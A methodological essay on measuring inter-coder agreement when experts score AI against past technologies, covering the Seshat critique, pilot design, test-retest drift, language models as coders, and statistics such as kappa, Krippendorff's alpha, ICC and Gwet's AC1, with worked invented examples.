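Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, dispute how well expert consultation worked in a study of whether complex societies arose before belief in moralising gods, who punish or reward human conduct. The study's data recorded expert disagreement in only 506 cases, or 1.1% of the total. The critics say the project rarely consulted more than one expert or expert source on a question, so disagreement had little chance to appear.

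One of the critics' examples is China's Shang dynasty. Seshat coded its later period as having no moralising god, citing the historian Robert Eno. The Database of Religious History has an entry by Eno, but also two by other scholars who contradict him. The critics suggest coding the god as present, or entering 0.66 to reflect two experts out of three. A single expert's answer would have hidden this dispute, though three entries are a very small sample of the field.

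The critics, who belong to a rival project, also recoded religious variables for twelve societies in one Chinese region. They found that Seshat's codes matched their project's database in under a third of cases. Because they used their own project's data as the standard, the low match rate is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that Seshat was wrong.

They also report that when the study was published, 63% of its societies had no expert reviewer listed. Seshat's team replied that this list was inaccurate and added more names. But even a complete review would not have measured reliability. An expert who leaves an assistant's code unchanged may be deferring to the assistant or may think the code merely defensible, and might have chosen a different one on a blank form. Experts scoring technologies should therefore never start from a table that someone else has filled in.

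Copied scores can also make a dataset look larger than it is. In the same Chinese region, Slingerland and colleagues found that 110 codes rested on only 16 separate observations, because assistants had carried earlier codes forward to later periods. A coder who scores the telegraph and then pastes the answers into the telephone column would inflate the data in the same way. Asking for a written reason for each score makes copying easier to spot.

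The blog post *Big Data in World History* (Book and Sword, 2019) summarises a separate criticism about missing evidence. In Seshat's records for Hawaii, moralising gods appear only when literate Europeans arrive, although Hawaiians probably believed in them much earlier. When critics allowed for belief before the first surviving text, the study's result reversed, and moralising gods came before large societies. The study was retracted in 2021. Coders who treat missing records as evidence of absence could agree perfectly and all be wrong, so the rubric needs a rule for missing records.

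Contributors to the Database of Religious History can answer "I don't know" or "Field doesn't know" as well as "yes" or "no". Splitting the "cannot be scored" option the same way would show whether a coder needs replacing with someone better informed or whether nobody yet knows the answer.

### From pilot to final scores

Before the real scoring, a few coders should try the rubric on technologies that won't appear in the final table. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding written and spoken language, says a coding scheme commonly needs two to four rounds of testing. Each round needs new cases, because coders who see the same ones repeatedly start to remember the "correct" answers and stop following the instructions. Three rounds of four technologies each would use twelve, so the designer should set these aside early.

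The pilot cases should be as varied as the final ones. Coders might agree easily about the fax machine and the shipping container but struggle with AI, so each round should include a technology that is still changing and controversial, such as gene editing.

After each round, the coders compare scores, discuss their differences, and revise the rubric. Any clarification must go into the rubric. If the designer explains by email that "copying" excludes legal penalties, the coders who read the email will agree with one another, but a new coder who has only the rubric may not agree with them. The chapter recommends that trainers give no guidance beyond the written scheme and never reveal what pattern they expect, so the designer shouldn't tell coders that the study tests whether AI is unprecedented, although some will guess.

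The chapter also recommends calculating the reported agreement using a coder who did not help develop the scheme. People who have spent weeks discussing a rubric share understandings they never wrote down. If only eleven suitable experts are available, three could run the pilot and the other eight do the final scoring.

The final coders then work alone, without seeing anyone else's scores. The designer saves a permanent copy of these first scores before any discussion begins. The Database of Religious History plans to let contributors read how earlier experts discussed a question. This should help them interpret it consistently, but their answers would not be independent of the earlier ones.

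Discussion is still worthwhile after the first scores have been saved. Suppose five coders give AI 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 on some attribute, then talk for an hour and all settle on 4. The standard deviation falls from 1.8 to zero. Perhaps two of them had misread a fact and the others corrected them, in which case 4 is a better score than the original average. But the final scores would look the same if the most senior person had argued for 4 and nobody had wanted to continue the discussion.

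Agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that the scores are reliable, because the coders were no longer working separately. Another five experts might have discussed the same item and settled on a different score. To measure the reliability of discussed scores, the designer would need to have several panels hold separate discussions and compare their results. With only one panel, the only evidence of reliability is the scores the coders gave before the discussion.

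Discussion can also distort the comparison between technologies. A panel will probably spend most of its time on AI, because AI interests its members most, and so remove more disagreement about AI than about past technologies. The analyst should therefore compare disagreement using the scores given before discussion, for both AI and past technologies, but can use the later scores in a forecast if they seem better informed.

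### Scoring the same technologies twice

Two coders may disagree partly because each one scores inconsistently. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this inconsistency among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas in a first session and seven in a second, typically about three weeks later. One idea, taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field, appeared in both sessions, and none of the researchers knew in advance that an idea would be repeated.

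The researchers often changed their ratings of the unchanged idea. Test-retest reliability for overall quality was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before anyone could confidently call it a real change of opinion. Consistency also varied between criteria, with originality at 0.60 and clarity at only 0.28 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, although these estimates are imprecise.

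The paper provides only weak evidence for the general drift its title refers to. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no shift. The weight the experts gave each criterion also showed no significant change. There is stronger evidence that individual experts are inconsistent, even over a few weeks. These experts were rating short research proposals, and their opinions of something as familiar as electricity might be steadier.

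A technology panel can run a similar test by having coders rescore part of the table after three or four weeks, without seeing their earlier answers. The repeated part should include AI and several past technologies, because one repeated item per person, as in the Duke study, shows little about any individual coder. Including both also helps show whether changes are specific to AI. If the AI scores change and the telephone scores don't, coders may have been reacting to recent news about AI.

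Repeat scoring shows how much of the spread in a cell reflects lasting differences of opinion. Suppose the coders' scores for AI have a variance of 1.5, and the average squared difference between their first and second scores is 1.0. Each difference contains the random errors of two sessions, so one session's errors account for about half of it, or 0.5. Subtracting this from 1.5 leaves a variance of about 1.0 for lasting disagreement between coders, assuming that their errors in the two sessions are unrelated. Without the second scores, an analyst could mistake coders' uncertainty about their own answers for disagreement between experts.

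### Language models as coders

Language models seem to solve the shortage of experts, since their training text covers both electrification and neural networks, and they can fill in a large table in minutes. Recent studies suggest that they can score some kinds of work about as consistently as people do.

In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT score drawings, mathematical solutions and stories by creative professionals. They ran the model 20 times on each work and treated each run as a possible fifth judge alongside four humans. Even with the least consistent run, the panel's reliability stayed within the range typical of human experts. The model's scores were systematically higher than the human judges' and varied less.

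In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues had AI models rate early engineering sketches. Most of the AI judges saw nine designs with an expert's ratings before rating a new one. The best AI judges matched the experts at least as well as two-thirds of the trained human novices did. On creativity and drawing quality, their ratings were sometimes closer to an expert's than another expert's were. The researchers argue that agreement alone doesn't make a model equivalent to an expert, so they also checked for systematic error and for whether the model and the expert would pick the same top designs.

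Neither study shows that several runs of a model can replace several experts. All the runs use the same trained model and differ mainly because its words are sampled partly at random. If the training text contains a popular but mistaken account of how electricity spread, all 20 runs may repeat it. Their agreement measures how consistent the model is, much as asking one historian the same question 20 times would measure how consistent that historian is.

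A standard formula shows how little the extra runs may add. If n coders have equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two coders' errors, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent coders. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Even with a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.9. Models from different companies may have less similar errors, but they learn from much of the same public text, so an analyst shouldn't assume that they are independent either.

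Showing a model examples scored by one of the panel's experts also ties its scores to the panel's, because the model then partly imitates that expert and may copy passing quirks. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a language model to match their researchers' first-session ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second session. The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher, but their ratings of an idea included unchanged in both sessions rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each researcher's change on that idea, Zhang and colleagues found no clear improvement, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real gain of 0.29 points.

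If a designer includes a model, its runs should count together as one coder, and the analyst should report the experts' agreement separately. Adding 20 nearly identical sets of scores to those of five experts would make almost any table look reliable. It could also hide a real dispute about AI, because the model's repeated scores would outnumber the experts' scores.

Models may be more useful during the pilot. If answers from repeated runs reflect two readings of a draft question, human coders may well read it both ways too, and the designer can rewrite it before taking up any expert's time. If the answers all reflect the same reading, the designer still needs to test the question on people.

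## Calculating agreement across all the technologies

Once the coders have finished, the analyst has several scores in every cell and needs to measure how well the coders agree. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a comparison of 43 agreement measures for unordered categories alone. Four measures are enough for most technology tables: percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). They can give very different figures for the same scores.

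### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of technologies to which two coders give the same score. If they match on 16 of 20 technologies, it is 80%. With more than two coders, the analyst can average the percentage over all pairs.

Percent agreement is hard to interpret because coders who guess sometimes match. Two coders guessing at random would agree about half the time on a yes-or-no attribute and about a fifth of the time on a five-level scale. Agreement of 60% is therefore poor on a yes-or-no attribute but much better on a five-level scale. Percent agreement also ignores the size of a disagreement, so scores of 4 and 5 count as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5.

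The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for chance. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders match. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would match if each gave the same number of "yes" and "no" answers as before but assigned them to technologies at random. Suppose Coder A answers "yes" for 60% of technologies, Coder B does so for 70%, and they match on 60%. By chance both would say "yes" 42% of the time and both "no" 12% of the time, so pₑ is 0.54 and kappa is 0.13.

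Kappa is meant for two coders and unordered categories, although a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses and a related statistic, Fleiss's kappa, allows more coders. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa can rise when coders use the categories differently. If Coder B had answered "yes" for only 30% of technologies and still matched Coder A on 60%, pₑ would fall to 0.46 and kappa would double to 0.26, even though the coders would disagree much more about how often the answer is "yes".

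### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha suits a typical technology table better, because it works with any number of coders and with ordered scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average disagreement between two scores for the same technology. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average disagreement between any two scores in the row, whichever technologies they belong to. If coders always agree, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If scores for the same technology differ as much, on average, as scores from anywhere in the row, alpha is 0. If they differ more, alpha is negative.

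The analyst chooses how to measure the disagreement between two scores, c and k, to suit the scale:

| Version of alpha | Disagreement between scores c and k | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they are identical, 1 if not | Categories without an order, such as whether a government, a company or a university led development |
| Ordinal | The square of the number of scores in the row that lie between c and k, counting half of those equal to c or k | Ordered levels with unknown gaps, such as low, medium and high |
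| Interval | (c − k)² | Levels separated by roughly equal steps |

The interval version is defensible for scores on ease of copying because most levels in the rubric each span a factor of ten in cost. It also matches the distance-weighted forecast, which squares differences between scores in the same way.

### Five coders score ease of copying

Suppose five coders give these scores. The scores for AI are the same as those for the vague question about copying earlier, but in a different order.

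| Technology | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Average squared difference between two coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Printing press | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Genetic engineering | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Public-key encryption | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| AI | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

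Five coders make ten pairs. For electricity, Coder C differs from each of the other four by one point, and the other six pairs match, so the average squared difference is 4/10, or 0.4. For each of the other four past technologies, one coder also differs from the rest by one point, so Dₒ across all five is 0.4.

To find Dₑ, the analyst could list all 300 pairs that the 25 past scores make, but the average squared difference between pairs is always twice the sample variance. The 25 scores add up to 73 and their squares to 253, so

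Dₑ = 2 × (253 − 73²/25) / 24 = 3.32, and α = 1 − 0.4/3.32 = 0.88.

The ten pairs of scores for AI have squared differences of 9 twice, 4 three times, 1 four times and 0 once, which average 3.4. Including AI raises Dₒ to (5 × 0.4 + 3.4)/6 = 0.90. The 30 scores add up to 92 and their squares to 332, so Dₑ is 3.44, hardly higher than before. Alpha falls to 1 − 0.90/3.44, or 0.74.

AI accounts for 63% of the observed disagreement in this small table, but it would affect alpha much less in a larger one. With nineteen past technologies like these and a similar Dₑ, adding AI would lower alpha only from about 0.88 to about 0.84.

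Missing scores can hide the problem altogether. Alpha can be calculated with gaps in the table, since the analyst uses whichever pairs of scores exist for each technology and drops any technology with only one score. Suppose Coders A and D, who gave AI 2 and 3, had chosen "cannot be scored" instead. The remaining scores for AI would be 5, 4 and 5, and alpha would go back up to 0.88, making the table look more reliable because two experts said they couldn't answer. The analyst should therefore report alongside alpha how often coders abstained on each technology.

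### How the choice of technologies changes alpha

Suppose the analyst removes nuclear weapons, encryption and AI, leaving electricity, the printing press and genetic engineering. Nobody's scores have changed, and Dₒ is still 0.4. But the 15 remaining scores all lie between 2 and 4, so Dₑ drops to 0.82 and alpha drops to 1 − 0.4/0.82 = 0.51.

Alpha fell when nuclear weapons and encryption were removed because they were at opposite ends of the scale, and the remaining technologies differ much less. The coders disagree no more about each remaining technology than before. A designer could raise alpha just by adding a few technologies that everyone would place at one end or the other. Someone comparing two exercises with alphas of 0.88 and 0.51 cannot tell from those figures which had the more careful coders.

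In a short table, one technology can change alpha a lot. If the analyst drops each of the six in turn, alpha ranges from 0.57 without nuclear weapons to 0.88 without AI. Dropping each coder in turn has less effect in this example, and alpha stays between 0.70 and 0.79.

Alpha is still a useful statistic here, because it measures disagreement relative to the differences that a forecaster wants to use. The mean scores of the three middling technologies are 2.2, 3.2 and 3.2, so an error of one point by one coder is as large as the widest gap between them. A forecaster who relied on one coder could easily pick the wrong one as AI's nearest neighbour, and the low alpha correctly indicates that risk.

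However, alpha is a poor guide to whether coders find AI harder to score than electricity. Calculating it for AI alone doesn't help, because with only one technology Dₒ equals Dₑ and alpha is always zero. Comparing agreement on AI with agreement on past technologies requires the spread of coders' scores for each technology. Reporting Dₒ and Dₑ along with alpha lets readers see whether a low alpha comes from coders disagreeing or from the technologies having similar scores.

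Hayes and Krippendorff say that the cases used to measure reliability should be a random sample, or close to one, of the cases the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. In his guide to ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff adds that the sample must be large enough to represent the diversity of those cases. The simplest way to follow this advice for a technology table is to choose the technologies for the forecast first, then calculate alpha on exactly those.

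### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between technologies. It uses the same model as before, in which each score is the sum of the technology's level t, the coder's leniency c and a random error e. Writing V for the variance of each part, the two common versions are

ICC for consistency = V(t) / (V(t) + V(e))

ICC for absolute agreement = V(t) / (V(t) + V(c) + V(e)).

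The ICC for absolute agreement counts a difference in leniency between coders as disagreement, while the ICC for consistency does not. The two coders in the earlier example scored four technologies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5. Their ICC for consistency is 1 because their scores differ by the same amount every time. Their ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77, and their interval alpha, which also counts leniency as disagreement, is 0.71.

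For a distance-based forecast, the consistency version is usually the right one if every coder scores every technology, including AI. If different people score different technologies, differences in leniency can distort the forecast, so the analyst needs absolute agreement. Absolute agreement is also needed when the levels themselves matter, such as when someone wants to know whether copying AI costs less than 0.1% of developing it.

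Here are the statistics for the invented scores:

| Statistic | Five past technologies | The same five and AI | Electricity, printing press, genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement, averaged over pairs of coders | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Nominal alpha | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Interval alpha | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
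| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The ICC for absolute agreement is usually lower than the ICC for consistency. Here it is slightly higher because the coders' average scores are closer together than random error alone would normally make them, so the standard formula gives a negative estimate of the variance in leniency. The two ICCs are nearly the same because none of the five coders is consistently strict or lenient.

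Nominal alpha is much lower than ordinal or interval alpha because it treats even small differences between scores as complete disagreement. Hayes and Krippendorff found the same pattern when five people used a four-level scale to rate how competitive a political candidate was, based on 40 newspaper articles. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76. The analyst should choose the version that fits the rubric before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to report the highest.

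Statistical programs can also calculate an ICC for the average of all the coders. For the six technologies, the ICC for consistency is 0.76 for a single coder and 0.94 for the average of five. The higher figure is relevant to a forecast based on average scores, but it doesn't show that the coders agree, because adding coders raises it even if they disagree as much as before. It also relies on errors being equally large for every technology, which is clearly untrue of AI here. Cronbach's alpha, which people sometimes confuse with Krippendorff's, is a statistic of this kind. Hayes and Krippendorff accept it as a measure of how reliable an average is, but not of agreement.

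### A separate figure and interval for each attribute

Krippendorff designed alpha to evaluate one variable at a time, so a table with twelve attributes needs twelve alphas. Pooling the attributes can produce a high alpha even when coders don't agree on any of them. For example, suppose coders score every technology at random, choosing 1 or 2 for one attribute and 4 or 5 for another. Alpha for each attribute is about zero. If the analyst pools the two attributes and treats every cell as a separate case, Dₒ is 0.5, Dₑ is about 5, and alpha is about 0.9. This alpha is high only because all the coders score the first attribute lower than the second. They still don't agree on how the technologies differ. Averaging the twelve alphas avoids this mistake, but the average can still be high when coders hardly agree on one of the attributes.

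Each alpha also needs a confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the data and recalculates alpha for each. In their newspaper example, the computer drew 10,000 samples, each made up of 239 pairs of judgements drawn with replacement. Alpha was 0.76, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

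With few technologies, drawing pairs of scores will probably make the interval too narrow. Six technologies and five coders give 60 pairs, but the ten pairs for AI all come from the same five scores, so they aren't independent. It is safer to draw whole technologies. For each sample, the computer draws six technologies at random from the original six, with replacement, keeps all five coders' scores each time a technology is drawn, and recalculates alpha. About a third of these samples would leave out AI, and many would leave out nuclear weapons or encryption, so the interval would be wide, accurately reflecting how much alpha depends on a few technologies.

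Even this method is rough with so few cases. The documentation for CRAN's *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistical program R, recommends the customary method for larger datasets and Hughes's alternative for smaller ones, and the package provides both. If the designer picked the technologies deliberately rather than at random, the interval shows how sensitive alpha is to that choice, not the margin of error for all past technologies.

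### When high agreement gives a low kappa

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 technologies has military as well as civilian uses, with these results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 90 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 0 |

The two coders agree on 90 technologies out of 100. Each says "yes" 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), which is about −0.05, and nominal alpha is also about −0.05. The coders appear to do slightly worse than chance despite agreeing 90% of the time, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

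*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows how kappa can be low even when coders agree on most cases. If two coders are each right 95% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of technologies however common "yes" is. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if the true answer is "yes" for half the technologies, 0.45 if it is "yes" for 95%, and 0 if it is "yes" for all of them. As with interval alpha, kappa falls because the cases differ less, even though the coders are just as accurate.

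Gwet's solution is a different estimate of chance agreement. He reasons that coders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they don't guess all the time. A random guess on a yes-or-no question will match the other coder's answer half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, but if they guessed constantly, their answers would split roughly evenly between "yes" and "no". Gwet therefore estimates the amount of guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" answers. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying by a half gives

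pₑ = 2p(1 − p), and AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In the example, p is 0.95, pₑ is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. Gwet gives a similar case in which two raters both classify 118 of 125 people as positive and disagree about the other seven. Scott's pi, the kappa-like statistic he uses, is −0.03, while AC1 works out at 0.94.

Gwet assumes that coders who don't know the answer are equally likely to guess either way, but acknowledges that this may not always hold. A coder who knows little about some technology but knows that most have military uses would probably guess "yes". The answers could then be very lopsided even with a lot of guessing, which would make AC1 too high. The older statistics, kappa and alpha, can instead be too low. Zhao (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, argues that they assume coders deliberately answer at random as much as possible,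 which experts working through a rubric presumably don't.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, also find that alpha and the versions of kappa for several coders perform poorly when cases cluster in a few categories. They prefer AC2, Gwet's extension of AC1 to partial agreement, or the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. In the example, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient is 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff object that unused categories inflate statistics of this type. If the designer had offered five answers instead of two and the coders had answered the same way, the coefficient would have been 0.875.

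Krippendorff denies that there is a paradox. He was replying to *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, in which Zhao, Liu and Deng analysed 22 such statistics. *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2013) quotes his reply at length. Suppose two doctors use a test for a rare disease on the same 1,000 people. Each finds one person with the disease, but not the same person, so they agree on 998 people but alpha is just below zero. Krippendorff calls the test "totally unreliable", since the doctors never agreed on who was ill and no sensible person would accept treatment based on it.

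Gwet replies that whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question from whether two doctors agree, and needs a different kind of study. He also reverses the example, making the disease very common and having each doctor find just one healthy person, again not the same one. The doctors agree on 998 people, and the coefficients are still around zero. Gwet takes this as proof that the low figures have little to do with the quality of the test. But the doctors never agree on who is healthy, just as they never agreed on who was sick in the original example, so Krippendorff could fairly say that this test is no better at telling people apart.

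For a forecast based on similarity, Krippendorff has the better argument. In the table, 90 of the 100 technologies have the same score from both coders, and the other ten differ from those 90 only because the coders disagreed. The row adds only noise to the distances between technologies, so the designer should drop it or define narrower levels, such as the share of spending that comes from armed forces. The 90% agreement is still useful evidence about whether coders understand the rubric, and a kappa of −0.05 would obscure it. The abstract of *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* offers a way to reconcile the two views. Scores that vary little contain little information about reliability, and the paper proposes measures of that information to report alongside alpha.

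A smaller example is closer to what may happen with AI. Two coders score twenty technologies on a yes-or-no attribute, answer "no" for all nineteen past ones, and split on AI. They agree on 95% of technologies, kappa is exactly 0, and AC1 is 0.95. The coders look useless by kappa and excellent by AC1, but their only disagreement is about AI, the technology the forecaster cares about. The analyst should therefore look at where the disagreements fall as well as how many there are.

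### How high is high enough

Krippendorff's cut-offs are the most widely used for alpha. Researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667. For kappa, many use the bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | No agreement |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
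| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

These thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch based their bands on personal opinion and gave no evidence for them. People often apply the labels to other statistics too. Agreement in the invented table with AI, at 0.74, would be "substantial" by Landis and Koch's standard but would support only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's. Agreement on the three middling technologies, at 0.51, would be "moderate" by Landis and Koch's standard but too low to use by Krippendorff's. Guidelines for the ICC also conflict, and an ICC of 0.70 is "good" according to Cicchetti but "moderate" according to Koo and Li. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2025) uses an example of this kind in its guide to coding to advise researchers to justify their threshold for their own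 study.

No single threshold could suit every table, because these statistics also depend on the scale. Two coders who are each right 85% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, will have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.66 with five. By Krippendorff's standard, the first value is far below the tentative range and the second is just below it.

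Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant to test whether agreement is better than chance, because data can easily pass that test and still be too unreliable to use. They recommend choosing a minimum acceptable alpha and using the bootstrap to estimate the probability that the true alpha is below it. In the newspaper example, that probability was 95% for a minimum of 0.80 and about 1% for a minimum of 0.70, so whether the data passed depended on the minimum chosen.

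The designer should set the minimum agreement for each attribute before seeing the scores, and set it higher where a mistake would matter more. For example, if a forecast of whether governments can control AI depends heavily on ease of copying, that attribute needs a higher minimum than one that hardly affects the forecast. If an attribute narrowly misses its minimum because the technologies are alike, it may only need finer levels. If it misses because coders interpret the question differently, it needs a new definition.

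## Comparing disagreement about AI with disagreement about each past technology

To find out whether coders disagree more about AI than about the steam engine or the internet, an analyst needs a separate measure of disagreement for each technology. Alpha can't provide one because it is always zero for a single technology. The ICC can't either, because it requires an estimate of the variance between technologies, which is impossible to get from only one. Recalculating alpha without AI is a poor substitute, because the change in alpha also depends on where AI lies on the scale.

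### Measures for a single technology

O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, reviews measures that give a separate value for each thing rated. Researchers often use them to check, for example, whether the members of a team agree closely enough about their leader to justify using the team's average rating. The same measures work for one cell of a technology table. Here they are for the invented scores for ease of copying, where xᵢ is a coder's score, x̄ is the mean score for the technology, and k is the number of coders:

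| Measure | Formula | Each past technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, s² | Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1) | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Standard deviation, s | Square root of s² | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Average deviation | Average distance between xᵢ and x̄ | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| r_wg | 1 − s² / (variance of random answers) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Van der Eijk's A | Weighted average over layers (see below) | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The variance is half the average squared difference between two coders' scores, so it matches the observed disagreement in alpha. The variance and standard deviation are simple and familiar, but they have no built-in benchmark for random answers. They also tend to grow with the number of levels on the scale, so an analyst can't directly compare a five-level attribute with a seven-level one.

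Burke, Finkelstein and Dusig proposed the average deviation, which also avoids any assumption about how people answer at random. Because it doesn't square the distances, one unusual coder affects it less. One suggested limit for acceptable disagreement is the number of levels divided by six, or 0.83 on a five-level scale. Disagreement about AI exceeds this limit, while disagreement about the past technologies is well below it. The average deviation also depends on the number of levels.

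James, Demaree and Wolf created r_wg, which compares the coders' variance with a benchmark, the variance that random answers would have. If each of A levels is equally likely, the benchmark is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-level scale. AI's r_wg is therefore 1 − 1.7/2, or 0.15, meaning that the variance of the coders' scores is 85% of what random answers would give.

The main criticism of r_wg is that people don't necessarily guess this way. If guessing coders favoured the middle, choosing levels 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, the variance of their answers would be 1.33. AI's r_wg would then be about −0.3, meaning that coders disagreed more than they would have by guessing. Some analysts instead divide by 4, the variance if half the coders chose 1 and half chose 5, which makes AI's figure about 0.58. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable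 value, but O'Neill traces this threshold to little more than a phone call and argues that no single threshold suits all versions of r_wg.

James and his colleagues also advised replacing negative values with 0. That discards useful information, since a negative value often means that the coders have split into two groups. However, none of this affects a comparison between technologies on the same attribute, because a technology with a higher variance has a lower r_wg whatever benchmark the analyst chooses.

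The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) would be a mistake here. It is 0.37 for nuclear weapons and 0.34 for AI, so nuclear weapons would appear slightly more contested. If the designer had numbered the levels in the opposite direction, it would be 0.09 for nuclear weapons and 0.59 for AI. Dividing by the mean makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as cost or weight.

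### Two camps or a few outliers

Two technologies can have the same variance in their scores even when coders disagree about them in different ways. If five of ten coders give a technology a 2 and the other five give it a 4, the variance is 1.11. It is also 1.11 if six coders choose 3 and the other four choose 1, 2, 4 and 5. The coders are split into two camps in the first case, while most of them agree in the second.

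The political scientist Cees van der Eijk designed his measure, A, to capture this difference. It is 0.17 for the technology with two camps and 0.50 for the one with a clear majority. The documentation for agrmt, a package for the program R, explains how to calculate it. The analyst divides the scores into layers, finds the agreement in each layer, and averages the results, weighting each layer by the number of coders in it. If the scores in a layer occupy S neighbouring levels out of K, its agreement is

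1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1).

One coder gave AI a 2, one a 3, one a 4 and two a 5. The bottom layer contains one coder from each of these levels, so its agreement is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The other coder who chose 5 forms a second layer, with an agreement of 1. The average, weighted by the number of coders in each layer, is (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/5, or 0.40. Gaps between the occupied levels reduce a layer's agreement. In a seven-level example from agrmt, a layer that occupies only levels 3 and 5 has an agreement of 0.47, compared with 0.83 for a layer that occupies two neighbouring levels.

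A is 1 if everyone chooses the same level, 0 if the coders are evenly spread over all the levels, and −1 if half choose the lowest level and half the highest. It needs at least three levels, so it can't be used for yes-or-no attributes. It can also give odd results with small panels. If Coder D raised AI's score from 3 to 4, moving closer to the other coders, the variance would fall from 1.7 to 1.5, as expected. But A would also fall, from 0.40 to 0.37, indicating less agreement, because no one would be left at level 3.

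The variance is probably the best measure of excess disagreement, since alpha and the distance-weighted forecast also use squared differences. In the invented table, the excess is 1.7 − 0.2, or 1.5. If some coders are stricter than others across the whole table, this adds roughly the same amount to every technology's variance, and subtracting the variances removes it, while dividing them does not. A is a useful extra check for camps in a large panel, but with five coders the analyst can look at the scores.

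Abstentions can hide disagreement here, as they can with alpha. If Coders A and D had abstained, AI's variance would have been only 0.33.

### Technologies near the ends of the scale

A technology can have a mean score of 5 on a five-level scale only if every coder gives it a 5, so its variance must be zero. A technology with a mean of 3 could have a variance of zero too, but it could also have a very large one. For a large panel, the highest possible variance at a mean of M is

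(5 − M)(M − 1),

which is 4 at a mean of 3, 3 at a mean of 4, and 0.76 at a mean of 4.8. A technology scored near 3 can therefore look more contested than one scored near 5 simply because the scale leaves more room for its scores to spread.

Nuclear weapons have an extreme mean score in the invented table, 1.2. Five whole-number scores can average 1.2 only if four coders choose 1 and one chooses 2, so the variance must be 0.2 and adds no information about agreement once the analyst knows the mean. The same is true of encryption, which has a mean of 4.8.

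Coders can also disagree without their scores differing, if their estimates all fall in the top or bottom level of a scale. Suppose three coders estimate that copying encryption software costs 0.05%, 0.005% and 0.0005% of what it cost to develop. The rubric for ease of copying assigns level 5 to everything below 0.1%, so all three must choose level 5. If they estimate 0.3%, 3% and 30% for some other technology, they will choose levels 4, 3 and 2. The highest estimate is 100 times the lowest in both cases, but the scores would show disagreement only about the second technology.

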